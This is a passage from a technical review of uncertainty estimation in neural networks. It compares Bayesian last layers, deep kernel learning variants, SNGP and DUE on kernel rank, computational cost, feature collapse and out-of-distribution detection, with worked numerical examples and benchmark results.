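The kernel matrix ΦS₀Φᵀ has rank at most d, however many inputs it covers. In the example, K is 3 × 3 but has rank 2. Every line satisfies f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) = 0, so the prior gives zero probability to functions whose values at these three inputs do not lie on a line. Two exact measurements at different inputs would determine the function everywhere else.

More data can't remove this restriction. Suppose the targets at −1, 0 and 1 were 1, 0 and 1. The straight-line model would predict 0.62 at all three inputs, and repeating the measurements many times would only move this prediction towards 0.67. The epistemic variance would still shrink towards zero, because it is calculated on the assumption that the true function is a straight line.

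A network with 512 features has 512 directions in which its function can vary, and training has shaped those features to suit the task. The network could learn |z| as a feature, and a weighted sum would then fit the V-shaped targets. But that shape would be a point estimate, with no uncertainty attached. A richer kernel expresses uncertainty about how the output depends on the features, not only about their weights.

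### Deep kernel learning

Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, take a standard kernel, which they call the base kernel, and apply it to the features instead of the raw inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / (2ℓ²) ).

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance between two inputs falls as the distance between their features grows. The backbone determines which inputs count as similar, and the kernel converts that similarity into a covariance.

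This kernel corresponds to a last layer with infinitely many features. For one feature φ and ℓ = 1, the power series of the exponential function gives

exp(−(φ − φ′)²/2) = Σⱼ [e^(−φ²/2) φʲ/√(j!)] · [e^(−φ′²/2) φ′ʲ/√(j!)], with j = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is the product of the same function evaluated at the two inputs, so the sum is an inner product of two infinite lists of features. A Gaussian process with this kernel is therefore a Bayesian last layer with one standard normal weight for each function in the list. The kernel matrix has full rank whenever the training inputs have distinct features. On the V-shaped targets, with φ = z and σ² = 0.25, the RBF model predicts 0.69, 0.30 and 0.69. Repeated measurements would move these predictions towards 1, 0 and 1.

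Wilson and colleagues train the backbone and the base kernel together by maximising the log marginal likelihood. The gradient first passes through the kernel matrix. With a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, its component for the covariance between training inputs i and j is

½( aᵢaⱼ − [(K + σ²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ ),

and ordinary backpropagation carries it on to the features and the network's weights. With the original targets −1, 0 and 1 and the RBF kernel, this component is −0.49 for the pair z = −1 and z = 1. Lowering their covariance would raise the likelihood, so training pushes the features of these two inputs apart, as we would expect for inputs with opposite targets.

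In the regression experiments of *Deep Kernel Learning*, the networks ended in two features. A Bayesian last layer on two features would have a kernel of rank 2, so the base kernel could add a lot of flexibility. On Kin40K, a robot-arm dataset with 40,000 examples, the root-mean-square error was 0.11 for the network alone, 0.05 with an RBF kernel on its features, and 0.03 with a spectral mixture kernel, which can also represent repeating patterns. The gain was smaller on most other datasets. On Parkinsons, a set of 5,875 medical measurements, a spectral mixture kernel on the raw inputs had an error of 0.00 after rounding, while deep kernel learning had an error of 0.29. These comparisons measure accuracy, and they don't show how much of the gain would remain over a Bayesian last layer with, say, 50 features.

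Like a Bayesian last layer, deep kernel learning treats the features as known exactly. A deep Gaussian process removes this assumption by replacing the backbone with layers of Gaussian processes. *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) compares fast substitutes for a heart simulator. Its deep Gaussian process has only two layers because deeper versions were impractical and numerically unstable.

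### What the richer kernel costs

With infinitely many features, exact deep kernel learning can't use the weight form and must work with the N × N kernel matrix, where N is the number of examples. Factorising this matrix takes about N³ steps, and storing it takes N² numbers. A Bayesian last layer with d features takes about Nd² steps to form ΦᵀΦ and d³ to invert it. With 100,000 examples and 512 features, N³ is 10¹⁵, about 38,000 times as many steps as the 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for the last layer. The kernel matrix would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Joint training changes the features at every step, so it has to repeat the calculation each time.

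After training, computing the variance for one new input takes about N² steps in an exact Gaussian process with N training points and about d² in a Bayesian last layer with d features.

The usual remedy is to summarise the function by its values u at a set U of M chosen locations, called inducing points. In deep kernel learning, these points can lie in feature space. If we knew u, the best estimate of the function at another input x would be k(x, U)K_UU⁻¹u, where K_UU is the M × M kernel matrix of the inducing points. The remaining variance would be k(x, x) − k(x, U)K_UU⁻¹k(U, x), which is small when the inducing points lie close to x.

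Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005) rewrote several earlier approximations in terms of such inducing variables and noted that choosing them is hard. Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, chose their locations and the kernel's settings together by maximising a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. This approach keeps the full kernel in the prior and uses the M values only to approximate the posterior. The calculation takes about NM² + M³ steps, and later versions of the bound work with mini-batches.

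Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, extended deep kernel learning to classification and mini-batches. Their method, SV-DKL, has four stages:

1. A backbone trained in the ordinary way computes one feature per class.
2. A separate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel acts on each feature.
3. A trainable matrix mixes the outputs of these processes, so that the class scores can be correlated.
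4. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and joint training then adjusts the backbone and all the later stages.

The ELBO has no closed form because of the softmax, so SV-DKL estimates it with one random draw of the inducing values per training step. The M inducing points lie on a regular grid, and SV-DKL interpolates the function elsewhere from its values at nearby grid points. This interpolation sets the remaining variance to zero, so the approximate kernel has finite rank again. For a kernel that acts on D features, the grid reduces the computation for each draw from M² to M^(1+1/D). With a 100 × 100 grid over two features, it falls from 10⁸ to 10⁶. The grid does not reduce the computation when each process acts on a single feature, as in the experiments.

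Grids become impractical as the number of features grows. Ten points along each axis make 100 grid points for two features, 100,000 for five and 10¹⁶ for sixteen. Wilson and colleagues note that the interpolation method they build on does not usually work above five dimensions, so they split the features among separate Gaussian processes.

### The Deep Additive Kernel model

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, take this splitting further and arrive back at a Bayesian last layer. Their Deep Additive Kernel (DAK) model has the following steps:

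1. The backbone computes its features, and a linear layer projects them to J numbers h₁, …, h_J. The regression tests used J = 16 and scaled each number to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Each number enters its own Gaussian process fⱼ with the Laplace kernel exp(−|h − h′|/ℓ). The output is μ + Σⱼ cⱼfⱼ(hⱼ), where the scales cⱼ are trainable and μ is an uncertain constant.
3. A fixed grid U of M points replaces each process with the estimate k(h, U)K_UU⁻¹fⱼ(U), which depends only on the values at the grid points. The regression tests used seven points, from 1/8 to 7/8.
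4. The Cholesky factorisation K_UU = LLᵀ splits this estimate into two parts, [k(h, U)L⁻ᵀ] and [L⁻¹fⱼ(U)]. The first is a list of M ordinary functions of h, written ψ(h). The second is a random vector vⱼ with covariance L⁻¹K_UUL⁻ᵀ = I, so its entries are independent standard normal weights.
5. The sum of all the processes is μ + Σⱼ cⱼψ(hⱼ)vⱼ, which is a Bayesian last layer with JM features.

With 16 projected numbers and seven grid points for each, the DAK model has 112 random weights and one random constant. Its output can follow a different uncertain curve for each number. An ordinary last layer on the same 16 numbers would have 16 random weights, and its output would be linear in each one.

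A grid with two points, 0 and 1, shows how the factorisation works. If the length-scale makes the covariance between them 0.5, then L has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). Halfway between the points, at h = 0.5, the covariance with each is 0.707, and the activations ψ(h) are 0.707 and 0.408. Since the weights are independent with variance 1, the prior variance at h = 0.5 is 0.707² + 0.408² = 0.667. The Laplace kernel gives a variance of 1 everywhere. The approximation matches this at the grid points but loses a third of the variance halfway between them.

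A finer grid reduces this loss. With the same kernel and the seven-point grid, the prior variance is about 0.96 midway between neighbouring points and 0.84 at h = 0 and h = 1, which lie just outside the grid. The approximation becomes exact as the grid becomes dense, and Zhao and colleagues cite this guarantee as one reason to fix the grid instead of learning its locations. A fixed grid also simplifies optimisation, because K_UU and its factor don't change during training.

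The Laplace kernel makes it practical to compute with a fine grid. In one dimension it has the Markov property, so once we know the function at the nearest points on either side of h, its values farther away add no information about its value at h. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort the grid as 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Each new point depends only on its nearest neighbours among the points already listed, so each column of L⁻ᵀ has at most three non-zero entries. The number of steps needed to compute them is proportional to M instead of M³.

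The additive structure restricts the model. For example, the product h₁h₂ cannot be written as a function of h₁ plus a function of h₂. The linear layer can sometimes work around this by learning h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ as its projections, because h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)². Zhao and colleagues accept that a full Gaussian process should do better when there are few features, but they regard the additive structure as necessary when there are hundreds.

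### Where the Deep Additive Kernel model still samples

In regression, the DAK model trains and predicts without sampling. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian posterior, so with Sⱼ as the diagonal covariance of vⱼ, the variance of the output before noise is

Σⱼ cⱼ² ψ(hⱼ)Sⱼψ(hⱼ)ᵀ + var(μ).

The DAK model's ELBO has the same form as the one in VBLL regression. VBLL can use a dense covariance, but the DAK model uses a diagonal one, which leaves out posterior correlations between weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest richer covariances as future work.

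The closed form does not extend to classification, where Zhao and colleagues average the softmax over random draws. The DAK model's scores are Gaussian for any input, so the VBLL training bound and the mean-field prediction formula could in principle replace this sampling.

Orders of growth are a poor guide to training time on small problems. On Kin40K with 16 features, training took 16 seconds for the plain network, 41 for a Gaussian process with 64 learned inducing points, 54 for the closed-form DAK model, 75 for the sampled DAK model, and 230 for SV-DKL. With only 64 inducing points, the M³ term adds too little time to matter. On CIFAR-100, where the backbone has 512 features, the Gaussian process was the slowest. The network alone took 43 seconds per pass through the data. The DAK model added 6 seconds, SV-DKL 17, and a Gaussian process with 512 inducing points 102. The DAK model's scores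 on these tests were mostly better than those of the other deep kernel models.

### SIKA-GP

*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) speeds up the same construction. Any matrix R with RRᵀ = K_UU produces independent standard normal weights, so the factor is not unique. SIKA-GP uses one whose activation functions have a simple formula, and most of these functions are zero at any given input.

The grid has M = 2ᴸ + 1 evenly spaced points, including both ends. Two activation functions cover the whole interval, and the rest are bumps arranged in L levels. The first level has one bump across the interval, the second has two bumps half as wide, and so on. An input falls under at most one bump at each level, so at most L + 2 functions are active. With L = 10, at most 12 of the 1,025 functions are active. The computation needed for a prediction therefore grows as log M instead of M.

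In the example with two grid points, the SIKA-GP activations at h = 0.5 are 0.816 and 0, compared with 0.707 and 0.408 from the Cholesky factor. The squares of each pair sum to 0.667, so both pairs describe the same prior. Adding a grid point at 0.5 leaves the first two activations unchanged and adds a bump of height 0.577 there, which raises the variance to 0.667 + 0.333 = 1.

The prior is the same for a given grid, but the fitted posterior may differ. SIKA-GP also assumes that the posterior weights are independent, and weights that are independent under one factorisation are generally correlated under another. SIKA-GP randomly samples only the active weights, in both training and prediction.

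On CIFAR-10, a pass through the training data took 17 seconds, compared with 35 for the DAK model and 47 for SV-DKL, all with 129 inducing points. But accuracy barely improved beyond five points, rising from 92.6% with three points to 94.6% with five and 94.8% with 1,025. ECE fell from 5.8% to 4.2% and 4.1% on the same grids. A method whose main advantage is handling fine grids with little computation is therefore less useful on this dataset than its computational complexity suggests.

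The speed depends on the Laplace kernel, which produces rough functions and has no smoothness setting. On CIFAR-100, replacing an RBF kernel with the Laplace kernel in the slower DAK model reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 76.1% but improved calibration, with ECE falling from 5.4% to 4.2%. SIKA-GP had an accuracy of 76.6% and an ECE of 3.5%.

### Neural feature maps

*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (Stephenson, 2026) starts from a Gaussian process and defines its kernel as φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), where φ(x) contains p features from a neural network and no further kernel is applied to them. This is the kernel of a Bayesian last layer. The method, FM-GP, uses the weight form to reduce the N × N inversion to a p × p one.

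Unlike VBLL, FM-GP trains by maximising the exact log marginal likelihood of a subset of the training data. This is a biased estimate of the objective for the full dataset. Stephenson found that a neural kernel needs larger subsets than a standard kernel does, because small ones lead to overfitting. FM-GP then uses all the training data to compute predictions, summing ΦᵀΦ in batches so that memory grows with p² rather than N.

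Stephenson defends the low rank with two theoretical results. The first is that, if some ideal kernel describes the data, there is a network with p outputs whose features reproduce the best rank-p approximation to that kernel's matrix as closely as we like. The second is that the predictions converge to the true function as the dataset and p both grow. Neither result establishes whether training finds such a network, and the second includes no explicit rate of convergence.

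A low-rank kernel can also be too smooth, with most of its variance in a few directions. Stephenson's remedy is to multiply two feature-map kernels, which gives a kernel whose features are all the products of one feature from each network. Two networks with 20 features each would produce 400. Multiplying the straight-line kernel by itself shows the effect:

(1 + zz′)² = 1 + 2zz′ + z²z′².

This is the kernel of a last layer with features 1, √2·z and z², so the model now describes parabolas instead of lines.

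On CTslice, a regression dataset derived from medical scans, FM-GP's squared error was about a tenth that of a nearest-neighbour Gaussian process and about a hundredth that of one with learned inducing points. Stephenson reports no calibration scores for regression, because every method received the same recalibration step, which largely determines the NLL. The regression results therefore support the claim that a low-rank learned kernel can be accurate, but not that its own variances are the right size. For classification, FM-GP fits Gaussian processes to transformed class labels, and it had the lowest ECE overall on tabular datasets.

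### Kernels and costs compared

In the next table, B is the mini-batch size and n is the size of a training subset. The table leaves out the backbone's computation. Rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the prior allows the function to vary, not counting the separate constant in the DAK model and SIKA-GP.

| Model | Kernel | Rank | Training objective | Order of cost per training step |
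|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer, exact | φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x′) | d | Marginal likelihood | Nd² + d³ |
| VBLL, dense covariance | φ(x)ᵀS₀φ(x′) | d | ELBO, closed form | Bd² |
| FM-GP | φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) | p | Marginal likelihood of a subset | np² + p³ |
| DAK model | Sum of Laplace kernels on a grid | JM | ELBO, closed form for regression | BJM |
| SIKA-GP | Sum of Laplace kernels on a grid | JM | ELBO, with random draws | BJ log M per draw, plus JM |
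| DKL with learned inducing points | RBF or other kernel on φ(x) | No fixed limit, but the posterior depends on M values | ELBO | BM² + M³ |
| Exact DKL | RBF or other kernel on φ(x) | No fixed limit | Marginal likelihood | N³ |

The kernel also determines how the variance behaves when a new input's features are unlike those of any training example. With a linear kernel, the variance grows with the size of the features, while with an RBF or Laplace kernel it never exceeds a fixed prior value.

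## Which models become less certain on unfamiliar inputs?

The three-point example shows that a linear kernel and an RBF kernel behave very differently away from the training data. In the table, the RBF kernel has a prior variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, and both models have a noise variance of 0.25. The variances listed there exclude noise.

| Input z | Linear mean | Linear variance | RBF mean | RBF variance |
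|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 1.08 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 8.89 | 11.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The linear model extends its fitted line, and its uncertainty about the slope affects the prediction more as z moves away from zero. At z = 10, the RBF model returns to its prior mean of 0 and variance of 1 because the covariance between that input and the training inputs is almost zero.

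Which behaviour is right depends on the true function. With noise included, the 95% interval at z = 10 is 2.26 to 15.52 for the linear model and −2.19 to 2.19 for the RBF model. Only the linear model's interval contains the true function if it continues along the line to 10, and only the RBF model's does if the function flattens out at 1.

The two kernels also respond differently to more data. If we repeat the three measurements 1,000 times, the linear model's variance at z = 10 falls from 11.19 to 0.013, because the repeated measurements determine the slope almost exactly. The RBF model's variance at z = 10 stays at 1.00, because under this kernel measurements near z = 0 contain no information about z = 10.

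A linear kernel's variance grows with the square of the feature size, so an unfamiliar input whose features are all half as large as a familiar input's gets only a quarter of the variance. An RBF kernel depends only on distances between features, so small features don't in themselves lower its variance.

### Feature collapse

Both output layers compute variance from the features alone. If the backbone maps an unfamiliar input to z = 0, in the middle of the data, the linear model gives it a variance of 0.08 and the RBF model gives it 0.16, the same as for a familiar input there. No output layer can correct this problem, which is called feature collapse.

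Collapse is a natural result of training for accuracy. If a network can separate cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, it doesn't need to keep any other information, so a fox may end up with the same features as a cat. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that discarding information about the input can even improve performance on the training distribution when the remaining features exploit accidental correlations.

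Deep kernel learning adds to this pressure, according to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort et al., 2021). At the optimum, the data-fit term of the objective is nearly constant, which leaves the penalty ½ log det(K + σ²I). This penalty is smallest when the training features lie close together. With two training inputs, the RBF kernel and σ² = 0.25, moving their features from a distance of 3 to the same point lowers the penalty by 0.51. The objective includes only training inputs, but a backbone that flattens some direction to bring them together also flattens it for unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's two-dimensional example, an unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost into a line and placed a point from a region with no training data on top of one of the classes.

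Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on whether they land inside the clusters of training features, not just on how tight those clusters are. Late in training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards their class mean, which is known as neural collapse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, a penalty that makes each class's features more compact, worsened out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Yet the detector the paper recommends rescales all feature vectors to the same length, which also brings on neural collapse early.

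### Why a last-layer Gaussian limits a classifier's confidence

For a classifier, we have to compare the variance with the score. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If we multiply an input by a growing number δ, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the scores grow in proportion to δ. The confidence of an ordinary network therefore tends to 1 for almost every input.

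Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer prevents this for two classes. The mean and the standard deviation of the score both grow in proportion to δ, so their ratio tends to a constant. Under the probit approximation, the limiting confidence is at most

s( ‖w̄‖ / √(πλ/8) ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of S, which is the variance of the weights in the direction that the data determine best.

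We can see how high the limit can be by treating the posterior from the three-point example as a distribution over a two-class score, with mean 8z/9 and variance 1/13 + z²/9. The last column of the table adds a correction, explained below.

| Input z | Ordinary classifier | Last-layer Gaussian | With infinitely many extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 0.935 | 0.903 | 0.881 |
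| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.979 | 0.888 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.682 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.561 |

The confidence of the last-layer Gaussian rises with distance and levels off at 0.986, so the model is more certain at z = 1,000 than at z = 1. The theorem's bound is 0.994, because it uses the smallest variance in any direction. Both figures are for the probit approximation, while the exact average approaches 0.996, the probability that the slope is positive. Confidence stays high far from the data because only the sign of the score matters there, and the three points make the slope very likely to be positive.

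A larger prior variance lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. This is why Kristiadi and colleagues included noise images when they tuned it.

They tested the result on images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. For pairs of similar classes from four datasets, the ordinary networks had a mean confidence of about 99% or more. With last-layer Laplace, it was between 51% and 68%, where 50% is ideal. These inputs are useful for checking the theorem, but they are no longer images because their values are far outside the pixel range.

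With ten or more classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the results were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace reduced mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mean confidence was still 99.9%, so a bound below 1 can still be too high to help. The AUROC for separating MNIST digits from noise was only 0.096, while a Kronecker approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.973. The gains were also small on real photographs, where the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

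The same paper tested stochastic variational deep kernel learning with the same backbones. Deep kernel learning's mean confidence on the scaled noise was between 43% and 59%. Equal class probabilities would give 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. The AUROCs were closer than Kristiadi and colleagues suggest when they conclude that last-layer Laplace generally did better. Last-layer Laplace was ahead in seven of twelve comparisons and deep kernel learning in five, including all three on MNIST.

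The generative VBLL classifier can fail in a different way. Far from the data, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the class with the widest distribution, as it does for class B at a feature value of −20 in the earlier example. The density of the features still falls with distance, so it can serve as a separate warning. Harrison and colleagues plotted the difference between the two class densities on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, and this difference responded well to distance.

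### Adding infinitely many features

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of features. With finitely many ReLU features, the variance of the score grows as δ², but with infinitely many, placed at regular intervals away from the data, more features become active as the input moves outwards and the variance grows as δ³. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation then shrinks as 1/√δ, so the predicted class probabilities approach equality. The proof holds for any number of classes and again uses the probit approximation.

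These extra features need no training. Together they form a Gaussian process whose kernel has a simple formula. For a single input z, its variance is c|z|³/3, where c is an adjustable scale. This is close to zero near the origin, so if we centre and scale the data to lie there, we can add the variance to a trained model without changing its mean predictions. The last column of the table above uses c = 0.1. The added variance changes the confidence by only 0.001 at z = 1, but lowers it to 0.561 at z = 1,000.

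The decline is slow, and unfamiliar images are rarely a thousand times as far away as familiar ones. The method therefore also adds the same kind of variance to the features of each hidden layer, where an unfamiliar image may be further from the training data than it is in pixel space. The results for ordinary OOD images are the false positive rates of a detector set to a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five OOD datasets. The first column of results is for last-layer Laplace alone. The next two add the extension, with its scales tuned either on validation data or on validation data plus synthetic noise images.

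| Training data | Laplace alone | Extension, validation data | Extension, with noise images | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 51.0% |
| SVHN | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 74.7% |

Tuning with noise images made the ECE on familiar data slightly worse. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single scale for each layer can't produce both high variance on outliers and low variance on training data near them. They recommend the version tuned on validation data when calibration on familiar inputs matters more.

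### Distance awareness and SNGP

The extension corrects the output layer, but it can't recover information that the backbone has lost. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes both the backbone and the output layer. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the full theory and larger experiments.

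Liu and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an input outside the training domain could belong to any class. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss then gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, this prediction has an NLL of 2.30 whatever the true class is, while any other prediction risks a higher one. To apply this rule, a model must measure how far an input is from the training data. They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty always increases with this distance. They acknowledge that the rule is cautious. For example, a classifier trained on trucks but not pickup trucks can sensibly favour "truck" when shown a pickup.

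Distance awareness requires an output layer that responds to distances between features, and a backbone that keeps those distances meaningful. The condition on the backbone is

L₁ · distance(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · distance(x, x′),

with 0 < L₁ < L₂. A function that satisfies both inequalities is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

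SNGP encourages the backbone to preserve distances between inputs through spectral normalisation. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a limit. The backbone must also have residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. If the learned part of a block stretches distances by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, it can't cancel the copied input. The distance between two outputs of the block is then between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between the corresponding inputs.

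These bounds multiply from block to block, so they soon become weak. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, the backbone could shrink one distance by a factor of 4,096 and stretch another by a factor of 130. At α = 1 the lower bound is zero. Liu and colleagues tune the limit because strict limits reduce accuracy. Even with a strict limit, a network with fewer features than input dimensions cannot preserve all distances exactly.

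For the output layer, SNGP approximates an RBF kernel with random Fourier features:

ψ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(Wφ(x) + b),

where W contains fixed draws from a standard Gaussian, b contains fixed draws between 0 and 2π, and D is 1,024 in the image experiments. This works because averaging 2cos(u + b)cos(u′ + b) over b gives cos(u − u′), and averaging that over the Gaussian draws gives exp(−‖φ − φ′‖²/2), the RBF kernel. The inner product of two lists ψ is therefore close to the kernel.

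The rest of SNGP is last-layer Laplace, with ψ(x) in place of φ(x). It trains the backbone and the last-layer weights by ordinary gradient descent and accumulates the inverse covariance of the last-layer weights during the final pass through the data. To predict, it divides the scores by √(1 + πv/8), where v is their variance, and applies the softmax.

Computationally, SNGP is a Bayesian last layer preceded by a fixed layer of random cosines. Gillis and Trappenberg also classify it as a last-layer method. Because the cosines are bounded, SNGP's variance levels off far from the data.

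### DUE and the cost of a finite kernel

SNGP's kernel has a finite rank, so its variance can shrink in places without data, as the straight-line model's variance did when we repeated the measurements. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a regression problem with a gap in the middle of the inputs. SNGP's interval in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million points from the same distribution it was as narrow as in regions full of data.

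Their own model, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), keeps the full RBF kernel and approximates only the posterior, using learned inducing points. Its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both dataset sizes. DUE trains the whole model from scratch by maximising the ELBO, with spectral normalisation and residual connections in the backbone. Unlike SNGP, it also normalises the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features during training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers could stretch some features by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks.

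DUE added little computation on CIFAR-10. It needed only ten inducing points, and a pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network. The next table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.932 |
| SNGP | 0.940 |
| DUE | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.967 |

Liu and colleagues reported 0.946 for the ordinary network and 0.960 for SNGP on the same pair of datasets, using a different uncertainty score. The gap between SNGP's results in the two papers is therefore larger than the gap between DUE and SNGP in this table.

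DUE also helped decide when not to make a prediction. On a medical benchmark with about 750 cases, the task was to estimate how much a treatment would help each person and to refer 10% of cases to an expert. DUE had an error of 0.91 on the remaining cases when it referred cases at random and 0.48 when it referred those it was least certain about. For an ensemble of five networks, the same change reduced the error from 1.14 to 0.76.

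DUE's backbone is not guaranteed to be bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound holds only if the limit on each layer is below 1, but DUE set it to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they don't guarantee that the uncertainty is correct, because the steps that reduce an image's resolution are also not bi-Lipschitz.

### Does preserving distances help?

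The strongest evidence for the constraint comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues. With stochastic variational deep kernel learning, the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.498 without the constraint, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with it. For another deep kernel model, adding the constraint raised the AUROC from 0.876 to 0.958. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections whose accuracy was about two percentage points lower, so the comparison changed the whole backbone as well as the constraint.

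Liu and colleagues tested SNGP's two components separately, keeping the rest of the network the same. CLINC is a set of chatbot requests, some of which fall outside the chatbot's 150 services. The image results are averages over ten runs.

| Test | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | GP layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images, ECE | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
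| CIFAR-100, corrupted images, ECE | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN, AUROC | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CLINC, ECE | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
| CLINC, AUROC | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

On images, nearly all the improvement comes from the GP layer. Adding spectral normalisation changes little, and the difference of 0.011 on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the variation between runs. On CLINC, however, the combination is clearly better than either part alone. Some of the improvement in ECE may come from recalibration. SNGP fits the scale of its kernel on held-out data, which Liu and colleagues point out works much like temperature scaling. They do not describe applying temperature scaling to the ordinary network.

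A more recent test also found a limited benefit from spectral normalisation and a residual connection. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added both to a small network trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several last layers that shared the network's frozen features. With both changes, the detection score on SVHN rose from 0.544 to 0.628, where 0.5 is chance, but the gain on the other five CIFAR-10 classes was modest. A score computed from the features without labels rose from 0.456 to 0.505 on those five classes, but it still ranked SVHN images as more familiar than the training classes. The paper concludes that the label-free score depends on the quality of the features, not on smoothness.

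Postels and colleagues question whether good OOD detection is enough, because a detector can separate two datasets without any information about where the classifier makes mistakes. They tested whether uncertainty rises with the error rate as the inputs gradually change, which is a different meaning of calibration from the one ECE measures. They compared SNGP and several other single-pass methods against dropout and deep ensembles as baselines. The tasks were classifying increasingly corrupted images and labelling every pixel of street scenes, both in corrupted photographs and in a driving simulator with changing conditions. The single-pass methods detected OOD inputs well, but many were poorly calibrated under these gradual changes. For some of the techniques that regularise the features, the strength of the regularisation was only weakly related to either OOD detection or calibration.

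One likely reason is that spectral normalisation preserves the Euclidean distance between inputs, which is a poor measure of how much the content of two images differs. Moving a striped pattern sideways by one stripe can change almost every pixel without changing what the image shows. Postels and colleagues note that it is hard to choose a suitable distance for such data.

The technique is still used for reasons besides OOD detection. In *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply spectral normalisation and residual connections to a deep kernel model that predicts thousands of related quantities, such as climate measurements. They report that the constraint was important for accurate predictions on new data. Their networks have only about five layers of about ten units, so the constraint takes little computation and the bounds weaken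 over fewer layers.

Training the features on many related tasks is another possible defence against collapse. In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) trained a backbone on 490 synthetic tasks derived from a theory of the retina, froze it, and fitted a linear layer and an RBF kernel for each of 86 real mouse cells. The model had a better NLL than an RBF kernel on raw pixels, and it kept some uncertainty even with 1,400 training images. They take this as evidence that the model avoids feature collapse. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that likelihood on familiar data can't be used to tell whether the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones.

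## Does training the features on the marginal likelihood cause overfitting?

It can, when the features come from a flexible network. In principle, the marginal likelihood guards against overfitting, because a model that could produce many different sets of targets has to spread its probability over all of them. The original paper on deep kernel learning (DKL) described model complexity as "automatically calibrated" by the marginal likelihood, with no need for regularisation or cross-validation. This protection usually works when training fits only a few settings, such as a length-scale and a noise variance. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) tested whether it still works when training fits all of a network's weights.

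### The argument about correlation

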